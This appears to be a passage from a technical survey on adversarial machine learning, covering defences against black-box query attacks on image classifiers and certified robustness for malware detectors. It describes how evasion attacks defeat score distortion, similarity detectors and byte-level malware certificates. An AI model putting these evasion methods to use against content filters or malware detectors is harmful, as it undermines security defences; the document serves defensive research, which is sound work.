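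Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to withstand such reversals. It divides each block of width τ into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. If the true margin lies r above the bottom of its block, b, the service reports

- b + hτ + (1 − h)r in a high strip, or
- b + hτ − hr in a low strip.

With the published settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 5.0 falls in a low strip and appears as 0.3. A true margin of 4.9 falls in a high strip and appears as 5.23, while 4.7 appears as 0.39. An attacker at 5.0 would reject a step to either value because the margin appears to rise, although the true margin falls. The defence changes only the top class's score, not its rank, so clean accuracy stays the same.

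Fu and colleagues tested only Square Attack, with 2,500 queries, but tried several adaptive versions of it. They started with 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 classified correctly, and the table shows how many it still classified correctly after the attack.

| Version of the attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, mixed | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
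| Reverses when it stalls | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts a worse result half the time | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts worse results less often over time | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The lowest figure for Dashed Line Defense is 60.9%, but the same version of the attack left the undefended network with 58.1%. The attack was therefore weak even without the defence, which added less than three points.

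An attacker who knows τ and h can improve on the tested attacks by reversing the defence's formulas, which takes one query. In the lowest block, reported margins are at most 1.8 in the low strips and above 1.8 in the high strips, so the attacker can tell which rule applied. A reported margin of 0.3, for example, gives a true value of (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 5.0. The same calculation works in every block, but none of the tested versions used it. The defence therefore depends largely on keeping τ and h secret.

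Fu and colleagues also prove that the standard attack rarely succeeds against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. The success rate is at most 1 in 2,048 if each strip type is equally likely, no step changes the margin by 0.5 or more, and the initial margin is at least 6. But the theorem covers only attackers who always move to a lower reported margin in small steps. Square Attack starts with large changes, which may be why its standard version fooled the defended network on about 28% of images. The randomised version is also easy to bypass, because an attacker can repeat a query until both possible answers appear and keep the higher one. This takes three queries on average, not five as the paper states.

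### Gradient confusion

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate distortion for each input. The defender computes how the scores depend on the pixels, then looks for a set of probabilities that would lead an attacker away from the true gradient. The method limits the size of the distortion and keeps the top label, so clean accuracy does not change. Computing the gradients makes each answer about 15% slower and requires access to the model's parameters.

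The tests used four score-based attacks with 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success rate fell from 99% to 31% and SignHunter's from 99% to 15%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Square Attack's success rate fell from 98% to 34%, although the AAA defence did better, reducing it to 27%.

The adaptive tests provide little evidence about this defence because Javeri and colleagues borrowed them from work on other defences. Averaging scores over repeated queries cannot help when the scores are identical, and this attack succeeded on 24% of images. The attack that reverses direction succeeded on 30%. Both did worse than the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 34% on the same network, apparently with the same pixel limit.

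An attack designed for this defence might do better. On ten ImageNet images, the false direction differed from the true gradient by about 25° to 84° on average. A small step in a direction less than 90° from the true gradient still reduces the true margin. At 50°, it reduces the margin about 64% as much as an equal step along the gradient. An attacker taking many small steps could therefore make progress, and tests limited to 1,000 queries may not reveal this.

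### Labels still reveal the boundary

Random scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion never change the predicted label, so label-only attacks work exactly as they would without these defences. Fu and colleagues and *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledge this, while Javeri and colleagues do not test it.

This limits how many extra queries these defences can force an attacker to make. RayS, as described earlier, can fool an ImageNet classifier with a change of 8/255 after a few hundred queries, and the tests of the three defences allowed larger changes of 12.75/255. An attacker can therefore switch to RayS and still succeed on many images, however well the defender hides the scores.

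If customers need only labels, returning no scores protects the classifier at least as well as distorting them. Distortion makes sense only when customers need approximate scores, and it makes those scores less useful. For one CIFAR-10 network, random scaling increased the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7% to 4.0–4.5%. Gradient confusion changed ImageNet probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2.

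### Detecting similar queries

Both score-based and label-only searches submit many slightly different versions of one image. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that exploits this. It computes a fingerprint (a set of hashes) for each query and flags any query whose fingerprint shares too many hashes with an earlier one. It often needs only a handful of queries to detect an attack that would take thousands.

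Hong and colleagues ran 24 versions of existing attacks against this detector on ImageNet. The detector caught each version on at least 99.9% of images, and the first alarm came within about ten queries on average. An alarm stops an attack only if the operator then refuses the queries or blocks the account. In this experiment the attacks continued after the alarm, and most still fooled the classifier on many images.

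*Blacklight* also simulated near-optimal attackers who could estimate gradients perfectly. The detector caught every attack based on one white-box method but only 81% of those based on PGD. The paper concluded that the detector was highly robust to adaptive attackers.

Later attackers add fresh noise to every query, which changes nearly every pixel value, so the fingerprints no longer match. Hong and colleagues reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4% this way, with an average of 148 queries per image, and the detector flagged none of them. The average change had a length of 13.7, slightly more than the length from changing every value by 8/255. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack with the same success and detection rates as a variant of this one, but with smaller changes and far fewer queries.

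Newer detectors use looser definitions of similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS, an attack designed to evade such detectors, beat the paper's own detector only by adding substantial noise. It also argues that existing detectors would probably flag the repeated sampling that Hong's attack requires. The measurements above contradict this for the original fingerprints.

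The argument is more plausible for a detector that measures distances between images. The noise in Hong's ImageNet attack has a standard deviation of 0.025, so two noisy copies of the same image are typically about 14 apart. Two unrelated photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 are about 78 apart. A detector could distinguish these cases, but it would have to search many past queries and avoid flagging customers who upload several photographs of the same scene. An attacker could also spread the queries over many different photographs, as Willmott and colleagues did to find a universal pattern.

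### Attacks with their own guarantees

Most query attacks offer no assurance that they will succeed. The attack by Hong and colleagues described in the previous section guarantees a minimum success rate for its noisy images. If the classifier gets at least a share q of them wrong, the attacker can move the centre of the noise by a distance of up to

σ( Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p) )

and still succeed with probability at least p. This is the smoothing theorem applied to errors instead of correct answers. With σ = 0.025, q = 90% and p = 10%, the distance is 0.064.

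The guarantee holds only if the classifier and any noise the defender adds keep behaving as they did during sampling. It no longer applies if the operator replaces the model or refuses the final query.

The method also does not guarantee a small change or a high success rate. The tests against defences required a success probability of only 10%. When Hong and colleagues required 90%, with σ = 0.1, they found a suitable distribution for 99.8% of the ImageNet images they tried. But the average change had a length of 41.8, more than three times that of a change of 8/255 to every value. Adversarial training also resisted the method better than noise did. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 21% accuracy under one version of the attack, although Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 6%.

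Chistyakova and Pautov offer a different guarantee for Contract And Conquer, which attacks a substitute model and retrains it after each failure. They prove that the method finds an error in the real classifier within about

ln(δγ/ε) / ln(1/t)

rounds. Here δ is the initial search radius, γ limits how fast the substitute's scores can change, ε is the confidence the substitute must have in its training labels, and t sets how fast the search region shrinks.

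The proof assumes that the substitute reproduces every answer collected so far and that a white-box attack can still fool it in every round. As the search region shrinks, these assumptions eventually conflict unless one of the altered images also fools the real classifier. If the real classifier has no errors within the initial radius, as a valid certificate would ensure, the attack on the substitute must fail at some point and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

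The number of rounds can also exceed a practical budget. With the published values δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99, and invented values of γ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 480 rounds. The query budget in the ImageNet experiments described earlier allowed only about 20 rounds of ten candidate images each.

The method still succeeded on every image, much sooner than such a bound would suggest. With labels alone, the average largest change on ResNet-50 was 0.153, more than the stated initial radius of 0.125, so at least some of the successful images must lie outside the region that the theorem describes.

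### What a higher cost is worth

None of these defences provides a certificate. Distorting scores or blocking similar queries doesn't remove any of the classifier's errors. An attacker who obtains the parameters can find those errors directly, and a transfer attack can find some of them without sending a query. Input noise changes the classifier's answers, but a single noisy answer does not guarantee how the classifier will label nearby inputs. The theorems for Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion apply only to particular search methods, whereas a lower bound on queries would have to cover every possible attacker.

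The defences may be more useful in combination. Noise forces the attacker to repeat queries, and *Random Logit Scaling* notes that repeated queries make an attack easier to detect. If the attacker can lose an account with each alarm, even a modest increase in queries could matter. In a fair test of such a system, the attacker would know the system's full design and use label-only attacks, noisy queries and queries spread over many accounts.

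The extra cost also matters more when the attacker needs many images. Suppose a service charges $1 per 1,000 queries and noise raises the number of queries needed per image from 74 to 7,400. Someone who wants to get one image past a filter pays $7.40 instead of 7 cents and will hardly be deterred. A spammer who needs 10,000 different images pays $74,000 instead of $740 and may give up, unless a label-only attack or a substitute model would work for less.

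## Can a malware detector be certified against a limited number of edits?

Smoothing certificates for images cover small changes to pixel values. For files, researchers instead count the bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. One method can prove that up to about 140 such edits, anywhere in a file, leave a detector's answer unchanged. Another can prove the same for a block of several hundred thousand overwritten bytes. Both methods work on real detectors, with a moderate loss of accuracy. But the attacks that most often evade undefended detectors change far more than 140 bytes, which exceeds the first method's limit, and many insert new content or scatter their changes across the file, which the second method doesn't cover.

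### Why Gaussian noise does not suit files

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, but it works as a label. In the machine code of most PCs, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal". Gaussian noise might turn 116 into 116.07, which is not a byte. Larger noise might produce a value that rounds to 117, which can reverse the jump condition.

Files also vary in length, and Euclidean distance isn't defined between files of different lengths. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte moves by one position, so the original and modified files differ at almost every position. Edit distance counts this change as 1 because it is a single insertion. The version that allows insertions, deletions and substitutions is the Levenshtein distance.

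### Deleting bytes at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) replaced Gaussian noise with random deletion. The defender makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability q. The base classifier labels the shortened copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the winning label. The base classifier was MalConv, a neural network that takes up to 2 MB of raw bytes, trained on files shortened in the same way. The shortened copies would not run as programs, but this doesn't matter because the detector only reads their bytes.

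Random deletions alone are enough to protect against all three kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker changes a file from ABCD to AXCD. The longest sequence that deletions can produce from both files is ACD, their longest common subsequence. The defender deletes B from a copy of the original with probability q, and deletes X from a copy of the altered file with the same probability. In both cases, a random selection from ACD remains. A share q of the copies therefore has the same distribution for both files, and so do the base classifier's outputs on those copies.

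If the attacker replaces r bytes, the shared part shrinks to qʳ. Let p be the proportion of the original's copies that the base classifier labels malicious. In the worst case, every copy outside the shared part contributed a malicious vote, and the attacker turns all of these votes benign. The altered file then still receives a malicious share of at least

p − 1 + qʳ.

Huang and colleagues prove that no other mix of r edits gives a lower bound than r substitutions. The label stays the same as long as this share is at least one half, so the certified radius is

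r = ⌊ ln(3/2 − p) / ln q ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof replaces the Neyman–Pearson argument used for Gaussian noise, which the researchers found intractable for edit distance. Their bound may be loose, so the true radius can be larger.

Even with a unanimous vote (p = 1), no file can have a certified radius above 138 bytes at q = 99.5%, since the formula gives ln(0.5)/ln(0.995) = 138.3. A 90% vote gives 101 bytes. Once the vote is nearly unanimous, the defender can raise the radius only by deleting more bytes, and at 99.5% each copy already keeps only one byte in 200 on average.

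### Accuracy and radius on two datasets

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 has about 70,000 files. Its malware comes from a public repository, and its benign files come from one Windows 7 installation with over 300 software packages. VTFeed has about 278,000 files from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

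| Dataset and deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Largest possible radius (bytes) | Median radius (bytes) | Median radius as a share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2, no defence | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| Sleipnir2, 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2, 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2, 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2, 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 | 137 | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2, 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 | 688 | 0.227% |
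| VTFeed, no defence | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| VTFeed, 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed, 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 | 0.012% |

At a rate of 99.5%, the detector's certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, the largest that a vote over 4,000 copies can certify. Up to six copies can be classified differently from the majority without reducing this radius. At least half of the files therefore had nearly unanimous votes, and a better base classifier could not have increased their radii.

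These certificates allow an error rate of 5%, compared with the usual 0.1% for images. The difference matters little here, since a unanimous vote still gives a certificate of 137 bytes at the stricter rate.

A classifier can work with 0.5% of a file. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because some signals, such as the file's size and the frequency of each byte value, survive deletion, and others recur in several places. The copies also complement one another, since 1,000 of them together contain about 99% of the file's bytes.

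The weaker results on VTFeed suggest that Sleipnir2 is an easy test. At a deletion rate of 99%, accuracy fell by less than one point on Sleipnir2 but by 12 points on VTFeed. Sleipnir2's benign files all came from a single installation, which may have made them easier to recognise. Certifying VTFeed's 27,800 test files took about 500 hours with unoptimised code, or roughly a minute per file.

Analysts often search files for known patterns with YARA, a simpler tool than the smoothed detector. When Huang and colleagues ran a published set of YARA rules on a sample from VTFeed, 83% of the matches involved fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could probably defeat most of these rules with edits within the smoothed detector's certified radius of 128 bytes.

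### Insertions, deletions and the malicious class

Some attackers only insert bytes or only delete them. If the attacker inserts i bytes, deletes d and replaces s, the altered file keeps a malicious share of at least

qⁱ⁻ᵈ (p − 1 + qˢ⁺ᵈ).

For a unanimous vote of 4,000 copies at q = 99.5%, this gives a radius of 138 bytes against an attacker who only inserts and 1,297 bytes against one who only deletes. Deletions are less dangerous because any shortened copy of the attacked file could also have come from the original. The attacker can therefore only make some of the original's copies more common, and if those copies almost never receive a benign vote, few of them are useful to the attacker.

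In the table of radii in *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the altered file back into the original, so their entry for deletions applies to an attacker who inserts bytes. A reader who took it the other way would credit the detector with tolerating 1,297 inserted bytes when the certificate covers only 138, a serious mistake because many malware attacks work mainly by adding content.

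Defenders can also accept a smaller certified radius for benign files to get a larger one for malicious files, since attackers seldom want a harmless file to look malicious. If the detector calls a file malicious when at least a share t of its copies get that label, the radius for malicious files becomes ⌊ln(1 + t − p)/ln q⌋, which grows as t falls. The table shows median radii on Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

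| Share of malicious votes needed | Malicious files (bytes) | Benign files (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 582 | 1 |

The detector missed about 7% of malware in every row. The gains nearly stop below 5%, although the largest possible radius rises from 597 to 918 bytes. To keep false alarms at 0.5%, the defender has to make the base classifier less likely to call a copy malicious, so the votes on malicious files are no longer unanimous.

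The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. At the same deletion rate, this gave a median radius of 137 instructions with 96.8% clean accuracy. Each instruction can contain several bytes, so these certificates can cover larger changes. But the defender first has to divide the file into instructions with a disassembler, and one inserted byte may shift several later divisions and so count as several edits.

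### Voting over windows

Other researchers certify against large changes in one place. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cuts the input into equal windows, uses a MalConv classifier to label each window separately, and takes the majority label. The windows don't overlap, so an attacker can affect only the votes of the windows that the change touches. The method uses no random sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty.

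Suppose a file has 20 windows, of which 15 get the label "malicious" and 5 "benign". An attacker who changes four windows can at best reduce the vote to 11 to 9. Changing five allows a tie at 10 to 10, which Saha and colleagues count as malicious, so the attacker needs to change six. In general, the label is safe against changes to Δ windows if

malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ.

A block of b bytes touches at most ⌈b/w⌉ + 1 windows of size w, where the brackets mean rounding up. MalConv's 2 MB input gives 20 windows of about 105,000 bytes each, so the certificate for five windows covers a block up to four windows long, or about 419,000 bytes.

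The next table shows results for Δ = 2, the smallest change the method certifies. This setting allows a block as long as one window. The undefended MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.61%.

| Windows | Largest block covered | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% |
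| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Clean accuracy falls as the number of windows grows because a small window often contains too little evidence. Certified accuracy is low partly because many files are short. Windows that contain only padding don't count, and Δ = 2 requires a lead of four votes, so a file needs real content in at least four windows. With eight windows, only files larger than 768 KB can be certified at Δ = 2. Half of the files in the collection are benign, so a detector that ignored its input would score about 50%.

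Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in their threat model, but their count of affected windows is valid only for bytes the attacker overwrites or appends. A single byte inserted near the start shifts the contents of every later window, so any of those windows could change its vote.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) treat insertions separately. They pad a file's header and each of its sections to a multiple of the chunk size before cutting the file into chunks. A section the attacker adds then fills its own chunks and leaves the others unchanged. Each added chunk can contribute one benign vote but can't remove a malicious one, so the detector needs a lead of only Δ votes. In the example with 15 malicious and 5 benign votes, the label survives ten added chunks, but an eleventh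 can change it. This argument holds only if the attacker inserts content between sections, because bytes inserted inside a section still shift the rest of it.

Both versions are weak against scattered edits. A two-byte edit can cross a window boundary and affect two windows, so three such edits can affect six windows and change the vote from 15 to 5 to 9 to 11. The certificate for this file covers overwriting a block of 419,000 bytes, but not changing six bytes in three places. Random deletion easily covers the six-byte change but can't cover the overwritten block.

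### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate limits every file to the same radius, whether it has 20,000 bytes or two million. Long inputs can usually lose a larger share of their content and remain recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore set the rate for an input of length n to

max( q₀, 1 − k/n ),

which leaves about k elements of any long input. If q₀ is 90% and k is 20, a text of 200 words loses 90% of them, one of 400 words loses 95% and one of 1,000 loses 98%. With fixed rates, these percentages would allow radii of up to 6, 13 and 34 words.

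An attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate, so a shortened text that could come from either version no longer has the same relative probability in both. The defender therefore can't just put the new rate into the old formula. The new proof uses the number of words left in each copy and assumes that the base classifier's correct votes fall on the copies that become least likely after the attack. The defender then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, starting with one edit and adding more until the bound fails.

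Huang and colleagues tested this method on four text-classification tasks, including spam and unreliable news. The average certified radius rose by more than 50% over earlier methods, while clean accuracy fell by at most two points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size corresponds to only about five more edits, because with 50,000 possible tokens and a few hundred positions, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million.

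The experiments did not include malware. By a rough calculation, if the defender kept about 1,200 bytes of every program, a 2 MB file could have a radius of up to about 1,200 bytes, before any reduction for the changing rate. This is almost nine times the limit at a fixed rate of 99.5%, but only 0.06% of the file.

### A proposed radius that the vote does not prove

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) returns to Gaussian noise but applies it to features instead of bytes. The method extracts the standard EMBER features from each program and divides them into groups of about 50. For each noisy copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. A vote over 50 copies decides the label. The paper uses the Wilson interval to calculate a lower bound p̲ on the winning class's share of the vote, and reports the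 radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲) from Gaussian smoothing.

That radius is not a certificate in the sense defined in the first section. The smoothing theorem requires independent noise on every feature, which makes the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. Here a given feature gets noise in only 8% of copies, becomes zero in 20%, and reaches the base classifier unchanged in the other 72%.

As a counterexample, suppose one feature of a malicious file is 0, and the base classifier answers "benign" only when that feature is exactly 0.01. All 50 copies of the original get the label "malicious", so p̲ is about 0.84 and, with σ = 0.3, the reported safe radius is about 0.30. If the attacker changes the feature to 0.01, a distance of one thirtieth of that radius, about 72% of the copies get the label "benign" and the vote flips. The decision trees that Giri and colleagues use can fail in a similar way, because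 they compare single features with fixed thresholds.

The interval is a smaller problem. It is approximate and lacks the exact guarantee of the Clopper–Pearson bound, but for a unanimous vote of 50 it is more cautious, giving a lower bound of 0.84 instead of 0.87. Collecting more votes would narrow the interval but would not correct the radius.

Giri and colleagues also search for the largest σ at which p̲ stays above one half, and treat the result as the maximum certified radius. At that noise level, the vote only just passes, so Φ⁻¹(p̲) is close to zero and the formula can give a tiny radius. Choosing σ separately for each file causes another problem, because σ must stay the same throughout the certified ball, and an altered file may lead to a different choice. Testing many values of σ also makes a false result from sampling error more likely.

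Even a correct radius in this feature space would be hard to translate into edits. The features include counts and sizes. Unless the defender rescales them, appending one byte changes the file-size feature by 1, which is more than three times the radius in the example.

The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that training on damaged features helps against similar random damage. The researchers altered malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code while preserving its behaviour. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the altered files and the smoothed one 99.86%, so few evaded either. When the researchers also corrupted 40% of the feature groups at random, detection fell to 84.14% for the ordinary detector but only to 99.60% for the smoothed one. The experiments did not test an attacker who searches for damage that would fool the smoothed detector.

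### How many bytes real attacks change

Huang and colleagues tested random deletion against five published attacks that keep a program working, one of them in two versions:

- HField edits header fields that don't affect how the program runs.
- HDOS rewrites an old part of the header that modern Windows ignores.
- Disp moves pieces of code to a new section and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
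- Slack writes into unused space in the file.
- GAMMA adds sections copied from benign programs.

The table gives each attack's median edit distance and its success rate, first against the undefended detector and then against the smoothed one.

| Attack | Bytes changed | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField, query-only | 17 | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| HDOS, query-only | 58 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
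| Disp, query-only | 17,200 | 0.8% → 0% | 10.9% → 0% |
| Disp, white-box | 17,200 | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Slack, white-box | 34,700 | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
| GAMMA, query-only | 2,100,000 | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100% |

These tests used a deletion rate of 97%, which limits the certified radius to 22 bytes. A rate of 99.5% would also cover a typical HDOS attack. But the two attacks small enough for the certificates to cover almost never fooled the undefended detector. The successful attacks changed 125 to 15,000 times as many bytes as the largest certified radius at 99.5%.

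The 54.1% for GAMMA on Sleipnir2 also makes the smoothed detector look safer than it is. When Huang and colleagues used GAMMA in a transfer attack, with the undefended detector as the substitute, 99.6% of the files evaded the smoothed detector. Transfer attacks with Disp and Slack had success rates below 3%.

Deleting more bytes cannot extend the certificate to cover as many edits as Disp and GAMMA make. To certify a radius of r bytes with an even threshold, the defender can keep each byte with a probability of at most about 0.69/r. Certifying against the 17,200 bytes that Disp changes would shrink a typical 250,000-byte file to about ten bytes per copy. Certifying against the 2.1 million bytes that GAMMA changes would leave most copies empty. Gibert and colleagues make the same criticism of the 128-byte result, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that certifying against thousands or millions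 of changed bytes remains an open problem.

Window voting covers more bytes, but only for attacks that fit its assumptions. Saha and colleagues tested 200 malicious files and found that an attack that appends bytes fooled MalConv 82.5% of the time and the eight-window detector 7% of the time. Disp scatters its changes and falls outside the certificate, yet its success rate dropped from 89.5% to between 1% and 42%, depending on the number of windows. GAMMA's success rate fell from 24% to at most 4%. However, these attacks targeted the base classifier, and Saha and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the window size and tries to change every window.

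A later comparison found much less benefit from smoothing. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same 600,000 programs and attacked them with edits ranging from a rewritten header to megabytes of added benign content. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 by the share of attacked files it caught, averaged over the range of edit sizes. The next table compares four neural networks with and without smoothing.

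| Network | No smoothing | Random deletion | Fixed-size windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Smoothing helped the two weakest networks and harmed the other two. The smoothed detectors also had an easier test, because attacking them directly took too much computation and the researchers used only files optimised against other detectors. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the benign content inserted by GAMMA fills many of the copies or windows, so their votes go to the benign class. BBDnn may have done well without smoothing because it examines only the first 100 KB of a file, and much of the inserted content lies beyond that point.

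The benchmark leaves out certified accuracy because random deletion would need about 4,000 copies of each file. With only 100 copies, MalConv took about 1.7 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with about 0.02 seconds without smoothing. Fixed-size windows were slightly faster than MalConv without smoothing.

A set of decision trees that uses EMBER's hand-designed features had the highest score, 0.80, but has no certificate. A certificate against a limited number of edits doesn't cover attackers who add more content than the limit allows, whereas a monotone detector aims to cover additions of any size.

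## Can a malware detector be certified against changes of any size?

A malware detector can be certified against additions of any size if no addition can lower a program's maliciousness score. To build one, the defender lists the transformations the attacker can use, chooses features that those transformations can only raise, and applies a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. The certificate has no fixed radius and holds for changes of any size, but it covers only the listed transformations. The detector is also less accurate because it has to ignore most evidence that a program is harmless.

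### Why the verdict survives

As in the first section, P ≤ P′ means that some sequence of listed transformations turns program P into program P′. Let φ be the mapping from programs to features, f the malicious score and τ the threshold for a malicious verdict. The proof needs two conditions:

- If P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), meaning that no feature of P′ is lower than the same feature of P.
- If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

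Suppose the detector flags P, so that f(φ(P)) ≥ τ. The two conditions give f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, so it flags P′ too. This holds however many transformations the attacker applies and whatever the attacker knows about the model. The defender runs the detector once per file, whereas random deletion requires classifying thousands of copies of each file.

The toy detector from earlier sections has the score 2x₁ − x₂. Suppose the attacker can raise x₂ freely by adding harmless content but cannot lower x₁. The detector is not monotone because x₂ has a negative weight. If the defender drops x₂ and flags every program with x₁ above 0.3, the malicious program at (0.5, 0.2) stays flagged whatever its author adds. But a harmless program at (0.5, 1.2), which the old detector passed with a score of −0.2, becomes a false alarm. Any detector that uses only these two features and flags the malicious program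 robustly must also flag the harmless one, because the attacker can raise x₂ from 0.2 to 1.2.

### Choosing features that can only rise

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined 13 categories of features to find which changes an attacker could make easily without risking breaking the malware. They kept eight categories, some only in part, and redefined many features so that easy changes could only raise their values.

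| Information | Easy change | Feature used |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Remove it | 1 if a particular trusted company has not signed the program |
| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Start using one, or switch to another | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Imported library | Add one, or load it at a different stage | 1 if the program imports the library at any stage |
| Number of files opened | Open more | For each power of two, 1 if the count reaches it |

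They dropped features that an attacker can easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

Histograms fail the first condition. The EMBER feature set, for example, records each character's share of the readable text in a file. Suppose a file has 1,000 characters of text and 50 of them, or 5%, are percent signs. If the attacker adds 1,000 copies of the letter "e", the share of percent signs falls to 2.5%, although the attacker has removed nothing. The shares always add up to 1, so raising one must lower another. Raw counts avoid this problem, because the number of percent signs stays at 50.

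The condition can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) retrained MalConv, the byte-reading network from the previous section, without negative weights. When they added unused sections to 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% of the files evaded the ordinary network and 0.6% evaded the constrained one, although the theory predicted that none would evade the constrained one. MalConv fills the unused part of its input with a padding symbol, and the constrained network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious, probably because malware files in the training data were smaller on average. Adding a section replaced some of the padding, which lowered the value of a feature that indicates malware. The researchers suggest forcing the network to represent padding as zero to fix this.

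Features recorded while a program runs need similar care. Incer and colleagues recorded many of their features in a sandbox, assuming malware can't easily avoid the file operations it needs. But Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can check whether it is running in a monitored environment. If it then stays idle, many of its feature values fall at once, and the proof no longer applies.

### What the guarantee costs

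Incer and colleagues trained their classifier on 500,000 scans and tested it on the next 40,000, repeating this for five dates. On average, it detected 61.9% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier using all the features detected 74.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The difference of about 13 points in detection comes from both dropping features and imposing the monotone constraint.

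A defender can recover most of this loss by running both classifiers and flagging any file that either one flags. One such pair detected 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and those detections keep their guarantee, but an attacker may be able to evade detection for the other 17 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't cover malware that the detector misses from the start. The monotone classifier trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first but only 44% in June 2014, when its false-alarm rate had risen from 1.0% to 4.6%.

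Fleshman and colleagues measured similar losses in accuracy without an attack, from 94.1% to 89.4% for MalConv and from 96.5% to 82.6% for a spam filter. Adding seven well-chosen words to each message had defeated the ordinary filter every time, but no added word could help an attacker evade the constrained one. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) started from a fully monotone network and relaxed the constraints to regain accuracy, which gives up the general proof.

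Microsoft has also promoted monotone models, citing the work of Incer and colleagues, because an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade them. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* extends the constraint beyond the original features to logs of a running program. New lines in the log can never lower the score, so a detector on the user's machine can act as soon as the score crosses the threshold, and no later activity can reverse the verdict.

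Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the loss for Android malware. Their detector, MalSets, starts from the text strings that DREBIN extracts from an app, such as the names of permissions. A language model converts each string S into a list of numbers, a small network processes each list separately, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position. If r(A) is the result for a set of strings A, adding a set B gives

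r(A ∪ B) = max( r(A), r(B) ) ≥ r(A).

The final layer has no negative weights, so added strings cannot lower the score. The earlier layers can use any weights because they process each string on its own. In an ordinary network, constraining only the final layer is not enough, because added features can lower the values that reach it. When Herzog and colleagues tried this, a white-box attack evaded the network every time.

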